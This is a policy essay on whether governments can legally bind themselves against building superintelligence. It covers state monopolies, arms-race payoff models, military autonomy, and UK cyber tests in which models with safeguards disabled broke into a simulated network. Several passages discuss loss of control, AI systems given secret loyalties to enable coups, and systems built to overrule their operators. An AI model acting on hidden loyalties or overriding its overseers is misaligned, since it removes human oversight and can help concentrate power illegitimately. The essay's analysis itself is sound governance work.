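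It's less clear whether an agency is a "person" under this law. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) lists US states, foreign governments and any "other entity located in the United States", but doesn't name the federal government. Agencies are probably covered, since otherwise they wouldn't need an exemption. Even if they aren't, the law certainly covers individuals, including American nationals abroad. An army chemist who made nerve agent under orders could face any number of years in prison, and life imprisonment or execution if it killed someone. A similar AI ban would give engineers and officers a strong personal reason to refuse to work on a secret project, unless they expected the Justice Department not to prosecute or the president to pardon them.

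The Chemical Weapons Convention permits a military purpose only if it has no connection with chemical weapons and does not rely on toxicity, but Congress joined these two conditions with "or" in U.S. law. Read literally, U.S. law would allow a military project that met only one condition, even though the project would violate the treaty.

### Covert action and the budget

The CIA and other agencies are subject to further rules on covert action. The president must approve each operation in a written finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a finding may not authorise anything that would violate "the Constitution or any statute of the United States", a restriction that does not mention treaties.

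Caroline Krass, a nominee for CIA general counsel, wrote in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Ms. Caroline D. Krass* (2013) that Congress had not prohibited the president from authorising a covert action that would violate a treaty that isn't self-executing. The action would still have to comply with any treaty provisions that a statute implements. In later answers to the committee, she promised to tell the CIA's director about the international law implications, so that officials could discuss whether to recommend the operation "nonetheless".

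Twelve years later, Joshua Simmons, a nominee under a president of the other party, took much the same position. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Joshua Simmons* (2025), he wrote that covert action must follow statutes, including those that implement treaties, and that the United States generally complies with international law "to the extent possible". Combe's *The Covert Action Statute* goes further, arguing that the statute gives the CIA domestic legal authority to violate treaties that are neither self-executing nor implemented by Congress, but forbids it to violate self-executing ones.

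These opinions are about operations, though, and a secret training run probably isn't an operation. The law defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. If an agency trained a superintelligent system in a data centre in Maryland, it would need a finding only when it used the system secretly against a foreign country. During training, the main constraints on the agency would be ordinary statutes and its budget.

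The budget may be the better tool for binding intelligence agencies. They generally need specific authorisation from Congress for their spending, and they may not spend money on an activity Congress has refused to fund. A line in the annual budget that denied money for training above a compute cap would bind them without any argument over whether the word "person" covers them. Congress would have to know enough to write that line and to notice a violation. The agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, but they can limit what they disclose to protect very sensitive sources and methods.

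Congress has restricted security agencies this directly before. In 1993 it barred the energy secretary, whose department designs American nuclear weapons, from research that could lead to a new weapon with a yield below five kilotons. In 2015 it limited military and CIA interrogators to the techniques in an army manual. Neither law relied on the word "person". Congress repealed the nuclear restriction in 2003 at the Bush administration's request.

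### Liability hardly reaches the state

In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) wants strict liability to restrain companies while governments are still writing regulations. But nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act, with many exceptions that courts can read broadly. For example, a Texas landlord claimed that postal workers had withheld her mail on purpose, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 in February 2026 that an exception for lost mail protects the government even when its employees deliberately fail to deliver mail (FindLaw).

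The exceptions that would matter for military AI are wider, covering claims that arise in foreign countries, from combat in wartime or from officials' policy judgements. The Supreme Court also held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from the sonic booms of military aircraft, that the act doesn't permit strict liability at all. Congress would therefore have to waive the government's immunity unequivocally before Aguirre's scheme could work against the Pentagon.

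Contractors have some protection too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a drowned Marine pilot sued the maker of his helicopter over an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. An AI company might struggle to use this defence, because nobody can write precise specifications for how a general agent will behave. But the government can also promise to cover a defence contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, which would leave the company's executives with much less to fear.

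### Britain

British law similarly presumes that an act of Parliament doesn't bind the Crown, including ministries and the armed forces, unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it ruled against a prisoner who wanted the ban on smoking in public places enforced in his jail. Treaties also need an act of Parliament to change domestic law.

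Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 expressly binds the Crown in a short provision. Nobody can prosecute the Crown under the Act, but a court can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful, and individual officials are liable like anyone else. This provision is clearer than the American version, and a British AI ban could copy it almost word for word.

A British ban on superintelligence would need to override section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. That section lets a minister authorise MI6, the foreign intelligence service, or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to do things abroad that would otherwise be illegal in Britain. Without the override, either agency could train a banned model in another country if a minister authorised it.

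### Would a government want to bind itself?

How a ban is worded matters only if the government wants to obey it. This is especially true in China, where the army answers to the Communist Party's leadership and no court could plausibly restrain it.

Aguirre thinks self-interest could be enough to stop states from building superintelligence. In his view, a superintelligent system would absorb its owner's power instead of adding to it, so China and the United States must each "independently decide" not to build one. A treaty would then assure each country that the others haven't secretly decided to take the risk. A ministry that fully accepted this argument would have nothing to gain from cheating.

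Few governments seem to accept it yet. Aguirre believes they privately regard such AI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons, and that each expects to be the best steward of the resulting power. He thinks changing their minds will probably take intense advocacy or a significant AI-caused disaster.

The opposing view is that states will break any promise because they fear a rival's secret project. Scher and colleagues want a treaty but take this objection seriously. They expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

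Which view is right depends a lot on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose it values being the only owner of a controllable system at +1, a rival being the only owner at -1, and an uncontrollable system at -10, whoever builds it. If both sides build controllable systems, neither gains. Suppose also that control works for both sides or for neither.

| Chance that nobody can control it | Cost of building if the rival isn't | Benefit of building if the rival is | Building looks better once the chance of a secret rival project exceeds |
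|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 77% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |

In the first row, building when the rival isn't gives the government a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. If the rival is building, the government faces the 10% danger anyway, and its own project removes a 90% chance of being dominated. So even mild suspicion is enough to make it cheat. A government that puts the danger at 30% can tolerate far more suspicion before cheating. Aguirre therefore needs officials to think loss of control is quite likely, or much more than ten times as bad as losing the race, though they don't have to think it's certain.

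The numbers are invented, and the model probably makes cheating look too attractive. If each project carried a separate risk, a second one would add to the danger. A government that suspects a rival project can also expose, sanction or sabotage it instead of copying it, and inspections would give the government less reason to suspect one. But officials in the same government can disagree. An intelligence chief who doubts the danger and distrusts China could be in the first row of the table while the president is in the last, which is a good reason to put the limit into a law that the chief has to obey.

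### What a drafter would have to write

Each state would promise in the treaty not to train or operate the forbidden systems, and not to help anyone else do so. The treaty would contain no exception for essential security and would expressly rule out the plea of necessity. A state that wanted to withdraw would have to give notice much longer than a training run, perhaps a year or two, and monitoring would continue until the withdrawal took effect. Members would also have to pass domestic laws that cover their own agencies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires laws against violations by "natural and legal persons", which arguably lets a government leave itself out of those laws.

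An American statute would need more detail:

- The ban would apply to the United States, its departments, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and to their employees and contractors, at home and abroad.
- No presidential finding, waiver or executive order could authorise an exception.
- No agency could spend money on a forbidden project, whether or not the project was classified.
- Officials who knowingly took part would face criminal penalties, and those who refused or reported it to Congress would have legal protection.
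- Congress would waive the government's immunity from suits to stop a forbidden project, and name someone outside the executive branch with the clearance to bring them.

The last item is the hardest. American courts are reluctant to hear disputes between branches of government, and the executive can ask them to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. A president might also argue that the ban interferes with the powers of the commander-in-chief. Congress would have a strong reply, since the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces and control their funding. But a later Congress could repeal the ban with an ordinary vote, as Congress did with its ban on small nuclear weapons.

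## What follows if governments alone may build autonomous general AI?

A government that can't or won't restrict itself might still forbid everyone else to build autonomous general AI, leaving the state, or a group of states, as the only lawful developer. This would reduce the number of dangerous projects and probably make the remaining one harder to steal from, but it would do little to make the system controllable. A monopoly held by one country would also give its rivals a reason to build their own systems, and could let its rulers govern without relying on people who can refuse their orders.

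### The case for a state monopoly

The simplest argument for a government monopoly is that fewer projects mean fewer chances of catastrophe. Suppose five companies are building autonomous general AI, and each project has an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one government project with the same risk replaced all five, the chance would be 10%. The real gain is probably smaller, because companies that use similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes. If the five projects would all fail together or not at all, replacing them with one would not reduce the risk.

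A government monopoly would also have no domestic competitor, so it could stop for six months to investigate a worrying test result without losing customers to another company.

Governments have counterintelligence services, security clearances and prisons, which should help to keep a dangerous model from spreading. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that government control could dramatically reduce proliferation. According to the essay, existing US law is adequate for taking over such AI as a military technology, but government control would also have large disadvantages for AI safety work.

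The security argument often relies on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite it to show that a large project can be kept secret, even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite it to show the opposite, because Soviet spies obtained key information from it. Both are right, since the project was hidden from the American public much better than from the Soviet government. For AI, preventing espionage matters more than secrecy from the public, because a trained model is so easy to copy.

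Supporters also expect a state to be more accountable than a company, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that a single international project would put the most dangerous AI under democratic oversight. Such oversight depends on how much the public and its representatives may know, which good security tends to limit.

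### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

American lawmakers faced this conflict between secrecy and oversight after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, transferred the bomb programme from the army to a commission of five civilians, overseen by a joint committee of Congress. The Act made the commission the sole owner of American plants that produced fissionable material, the explosive ingredient of a bomb. It exempted research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, much as a compute cap exempts small training runs.

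The monopoly worked well at home, where private companies ran many of the plants under contract but none owned a bomb. It was much less successful abroad. The Act ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner, and Britain decided within months to build its own bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain did so in 1952.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is also a weaker precedent than it looks. The government already owned nearly all the plants, material and secrets, so the Act mostly kept companies out of a business they had never been in. AI companies already own the chips and models and employ most of the experts. A government would have to buy or seize what these companies own, and their customers would notice. Congress loosened even the nuclear monopoly after eight years, when it gave way to industry and let private companies own reactors.

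### A Manhattan Project for AI, and MAGIC

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for the project in defence supplies. It didn't ask Congress to stop any company from working alone, so despite its name the programme would not have created a government monopoly. It would therefore have lacked a monopoly's main safety advantage, because it would have added public money to the existing race without removing any competitors.

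MAGIC would be far more exclusive, because it would be the world's only lawful developer of AI above a training limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting that limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would order cloud providers to block larger runs and would deny AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

| Arrangement | Private companies at home | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Could work as contractors, but not own the main plants | Free to build their own bombs |
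| 2024 "Manhattan Project-like" proposal | Free to continue, with government contracts | Free to build their own systems |
| MAGIC | Forbidden to train above the threshold | Members forbidden too; others face export controls |

Cloud providers are poorly suited to enforcing the limit on armed forces, because an army can train a model in its own data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues leave this case to the member states, which would verify one another's compliance, and say they don't address whether the plan is politically feasible. Some downloadable models now exceed their threshold, so the consortium would start with a monopoly on training new models but not on owning powerful ones.

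### Loss of control doesn't depend on the owner

Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well at its tasks, and nobody can reliably determine the system's goals from those numbers. Aguirre therefore argues that if builders can't check the goals of a system that acts without them and is more capable than they are, they can't count on being able to correct it. The same argument applies to governments, because a defence ministry would use much the same training methods as a company and probably hire the same engineers.

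Katzke and Futerman argue that a government would race for superintelligence mainly because it expected a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that this expectation makes the risk worse in two ways. First, a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. Second, a decisive lead implies that capabilities would jump very quickly, because rivals would catch up if progress were gradual. Control methods that worked on one system might then fail on its much stronger successor, with little time to invent new ones.

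The best reply is that a state could be more careful. MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and only then slowly make them more capable. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Such a rule would be very expensive for competing companies to follow.

But any safety here comes from the rule, and a licensing authority could impose the same rule on a company. State ownership alone doesn't make a laboratory careful, as the anthrax leak from the Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk showed.

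Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer designs they hope to find, and that several independent groups might make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory. They also mention that safety research could itself create a risk. MAGIC might learn to get the same capability out of a smaller model, which would be easier to understand, but if the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful.

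Some people doubt the stakes are this high. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" as one possible result of building such AI, because bottlenecks could slow it down and competitors could soon catch up. Loss of control would then be less worrying, but a government would also have little reason to want a monopoly.

### An exemption for one state invites the others

Suppose Congress banned private work on superintelligence and gave it to a laboratory under the Pentagon. Officials in Beijing would probably conclude that Washington thought it worth having. Katzke and Futerman write about racing rather than legal exemptions, but their argument carries over:

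1. Washington wants the system because it could give a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making an enemy's nuclear forces useless.
2. Beijing understands this and sees the American project as a threat to its survival.
3. Beijing can steal the work, build its own system, or attack the data centres before the project is finished. A limited attack, by hackers or with conventional weapons, might look less dangerous than waiting.
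4. Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can get in, China keeps pace. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. China is unlikely to be unaware of the project's progress, because the data centres would be enormous. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war.

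If one exemption led to five national projects, the chance of catastrophe would return to the original 41%, and armies would be running the projects.

Defenders of a national monopoly reply that rivals will build such systems anyway. Katzke and Futerman take this argument seriously. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will therefore build the system, even though doing so also puts everyone else's survival at a 10% risk.

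Their more general model is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, with the payoffs ordered as their argument requires, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a state could hold back with quite weak evidence of its rival's good faith.

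This result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If officials thought winning alone was worth more than mutual restraint, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does. A government that insists on an exemption for its own project gives its rivals some evidence that it thinks this way, which makes them less likely to trust it.

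*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) also supports the optimistic side. It uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman are probably too confident that rivals could detect cheating. They accept that arms control for AI in general is likely to fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They expect a superintelligence project to be an exception, since it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. But companies now train general agents in huge data centres for ordinary customers, and a ministry could use the same models. Katzke and Futerman also warn that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a superintelligence project harder to detect.

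### Rulers who no longer need soldiers and officials

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he had disobeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours, and it ended the same night.

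Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-enabled coups* that a leader might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. Even a dictator now depends on them to use force and run the government, and enough refusals can stop him. AI that surpassed the best human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking could do much of this work, and it might not refuse.

*AI-enabled coups* describes several ways AI could help someone stage a coup. A head of state could openly replace officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside the project could give the systems a secret loyalty that survives after other people start using them. A few officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to build up power until they were ready for a coup. Its summary names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials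 as the most likely plotters, and warns that established democracies are vulnerable too.

Giving the executive a legal monopoly would make the last of these routes much easier, because exclusive access would be official policy. Secrecy would also help, and Katzke and Futerman point out that a race would require the government to build the system quickly, in secret and without public input. An American victory meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

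A state could also become less accountable to its citizens without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' work, taxes and military service. If AI supplied labour and security, elections might continue, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

The most obvious reply is that a company could do the same. This is a strong point, because leaders of AI projects are also on Davidson and colleagues' list, and chief executives don't face elections. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two dangers. Governments could use such AI for surveillance and control until they became despotic. If it spread quickly to private groups instead, states could lose their legitimacy and their ability to govern. The paper argues that free societies have to stay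 in a narrow corridor between the two. A government monopoly makes despotism more likely, though it reduces the risk that the state loses its authority.

Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight, and adaptable rules. Davidson and colleagues want clear rules for how governments may use advanced AI, closer oversight of the projects, and audits for secret loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the best systems, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

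The last two recommendations fit badly with a monopoly. If the law allows only one developer, there are no independent suppliers. Congress and the courts could still have their own access to the government's system, but they would be relying on a model the executive had trained.

The system itself could also refuse illegal orders, as a good soldier would. Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligent system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. That would protect the public from a would-be dictator, but it conflicts with keeping the system under control, because a system that can overrule a president for good reasons might also do so for bad ones. Whoever trained the system would also decide which orders it treated as illegal.

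### Does an international monopoly do better?

The clearest advantage of an international monopoly is in answering the rivalry objection. If both the United States and China belonged to MAGIC, neither would have to fear the other owning the system alone. But if China stayed out, MAGIC would look to Beijing much like an American project with allies.

Shared control should also make a coup harder, because no single president or general would command the laboratory. But the few people who ran it might control something more powerful than any army, and they wouldn't face an election. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that giving every member access to the laboratory would weaken security, so they propose broad participation in the moratorium but would limit the most advanced research to fewer members. Most members would then have to trust a laboratory they couldn't fully see into. In return,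 they would get a share of the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

A government consortium helps least with loss of control. With no rival to beat, it could go slowly, which is a major benefit. But if it built a superintelligent system it couldn't control, everyone would be in the same danger as if a company had built it.

### The NSA and the codebreaking research

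No government has a monopoly on general AI, but the United States has recently tried to restrict one of the technology's abilities. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

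The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had reportedly asked the companies to pause this research. In a joint statement that didn't mention a pause, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and begun adding safeguards so that their models wouldn't help people develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

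Later reports differ on whether all the companies complied. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that this was unclear. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They said Google's research nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The joint statement neither announced nor denied a pause, so it is consistent with one.

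The NSA is also considering rules that would go further. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

If the companies did pause, the government restricted an important line of research at several leading laboratories without a new law, apparently only by asking. That supports the view that a state could take control of advanced AI quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about codebreaking, so it may not have needed to apply much pressure.

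The case is less encouraging about accountability. VandeHei reports that the discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He also thinks the government handled the encryption problem well, and he may be right, but voters had no chance to judge that for themselves.

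Calling this a state monopoly would be a mistake. No public evidence shows what the NSA is doing with AI in its own codebreaking, so outsiders cannot tell whether it wants to reserve the capability or just slow its spread. A pause that applied only to companies would leave the agency free to continue, and a first look would let it exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. But the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to stronger encryption, and did so sooner than the companies expected. An agency that wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own use would be unlikely to do that.

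The US government also cannot stop the work abroad. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. One of the anonymous sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

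History suggests that Soghoian is right in the long run, but that a secret can last for a while. IBM researchers discovered a powerful codebreaking method, differential cryptanalysis, in 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. Such a secret is unlikely to last 16 years again if several countries have AI that can look for it.

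The restrictions also cover only one use of the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still own them and can train stronger ones, which may be better at breaking codes even if no one intended it. A government that wanted to keep autonomous general AI to itself would have to stop the companies from training stronger models.

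## Why do armed forces and intelligence services want autonomous AI?

Armed forces mostly want autonomy for machines that must keep working when nobody can steer them, whether because an enemy has jammed the radio, there isn't time for a person to react, or there aren't enough soldiers. They also fear that a rival will get such machines first. Narrow systems can meet most of these needs, so a tool-only limit would hardly affect them. Cyber operations are the main exception, because the AI systems now best at them are general-purpose.

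### Jammed radios

A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio and watches its video feed, so a jammer that breaks either link usually makes the attack fail. The signal tends to be weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees and buildings and approaches the jammers that protect its target.

Both armies in Ukraine control some drones through an optical fibre that unspools behind them. Jammers can't interfere with the fibre, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. Both armies also use software that finishes the attack. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software locks on to its image and flies the drone the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20%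 to around 70–80%. These figures are rough, but even half that gain would matter a lot to an army that uses thousands of drones a day.

When Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with drones hidden in lorries, it used autonomy as a backup. It said afterwards that some of the drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route under AI control. But most drones in the war still depend on a pilot. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year, while Ukraine had the capacity to make more than four million drones.

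Software that recognises a tank and flies a drone into it does a single job, so it is far from autonomous general AI. It still raises a problem for human control of lethal force, because a pilot who has lost the link to the drone can't call off the attack if a bus full of civilians pulls up.

### Speed

A ship's radar can't detect a missile that is below the horizon. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At twice the speed of sound, the missile hits the ship about 40 seconds later. In that time, sailors would have to identify it, decide to fire and aim, possibly with several missiles arriving at once. For decades, navies have used guns that can carry out these steps automatically.

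More recently, armed forces have also wanted AI to speed up planning. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

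In Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly, a former combat pilot who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, gave the usual reason for wanting autonomous AI. He expects adversaries to use AI to decide quickly where to put their forces and when to fire. They might then fight more effectively than the United States if it keeps a person in the kill chain, as Kelly wants it to.

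I think the argument from speed is much weaker for planning than for missile defence. A staff takes days to plan a campaign, so a general who spends ten minutes checking an AI's plan loses little time. The argument would be stronger if an enemy's AI could change its plan every few minutes.

### More drones than pilots

President Zelensky said that the 117 drones in Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases had 117 operators. An army that wants to launch thousands of drones at once can't assign an operator to each one.

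*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 on a Ukrainian unit that used software from the company Swarmer to send out drones in small groups, typically one scout and two bombers. Soldiers chose the target area, and the software worked out the approach and which drone should strike when. A mission took three people instead of nine. This still required one person per drone, so the main savings in personnel would come with larger groups, such as the 25 drones that the company had tested together.

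The Pentagon wants to spend far more on autonomous systems. Its request for fiscal year 2027 included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and supplying troops under attack, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of $54.6 billion for the office in charge, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before. The group took over a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, and an official told Breaking Defense (2026) that it is testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies.

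The $53.6 billion request is weaker evidence of demand for AI than it first appears. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it covers all unmanned efforts, including procurement, maintenance and training. Much of the money would therefore pay for aircraft, boats and spare parts.

Much of the autonomy money is probably in doubt in Congress too. The Pentagon's overall request relied on $350 billion from reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids a Senate filibuster. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

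Congress still supports military use of autonomous AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost $92 billion more than the discretionary request for areas including drones and defences against them. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would also create a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

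### Too few soldiers

Some armies can't fill their existing jobs. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. South Korea's armed forces shrank by a fifth in six years, to about 450,000 troops in 2025, mainly because there are fewer young men to conscript. These shortages give both countries a reason to want autonomous sentries and supply vehicles that has little to do with arms races. The US Army, by contrast, met its 2025 recruiting goal months early.

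Headquarters and intelligence services need staff too, and narrow machines are less useful for this work. Hegseth's strategy would give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial models, and another of its projects would develop agents for office work. An analyst who asks such a model to translate intercepts and then checks the result is using tool AI, but an agency that wanted to replace the analyst would need something closer to autonomous general AI.

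### Fear of a rival's lead

Hegseth's strategy calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". He told the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, so he was accepting some risk that the models won't do this.

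China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), give American officials some grounds for this fear. Two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several requests:

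- a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek;
- a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models, with "intelligent attack" among its functions;
- a DeepSeek system for translation, extracting key information, analysing flight paths and comparing images;
- a DeepSeek model for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

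In May 2025, one laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to help it model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. US export controls restrict this purchase, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, one of the strictest tool-only plans, would allow it because clusters of up to sixteen H100s would go unmonitored.

These documents show what Chinese units asked for, not what they received or whether it worked. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess how widely the PLA uses American chips. They wrote the article to support tighter export controls, but they are probably right that the PLA is adopting commercial language models for many kinds of work.

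McFaul and Bresnick report that many Chinese strategists expect the force that adopts AI better to have an advantage. Hegseth wrote almost exactly the same thing, so each side can cite the other's documents as a reason to hurry.

Fear of a rival differs from the other motives because no particular machine can satisfy it. An army that wants to stay ahead always needs something better than its rival has, whereas an army that only needs to stop missiles can settle for a gun that does so reliably.

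### Cyber operations need general agents

An attacker breaking into an unfamiliar network has to make a plan, write software, work out how the network's systems function and change course when something fails. A system that can do all this is much more general than the ship's gun. Intelligence services want such a system because skilled hackers are scarce and software can run many operations at once.

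The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, which represents the computers of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks, but not into this one.

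The figures below are from AISI's tests of three OpenAI models, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes are a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. But the improvement since the spring is too large to be luck. Until April, no model had completed even AISI's small, weakly defended network, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on the new one, came out only in July.

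The tests were easier than a real operation in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, the network was smaller than most corporate ones, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the models had no internet access, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes the results a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a better guide to what an intelligence service could do, since a government can probably get a version with fewer restrictions. The lack of defenders in the tests is a more serious limitation for such a service, because a spy usually needs to stay hidden for months and the tests didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection.

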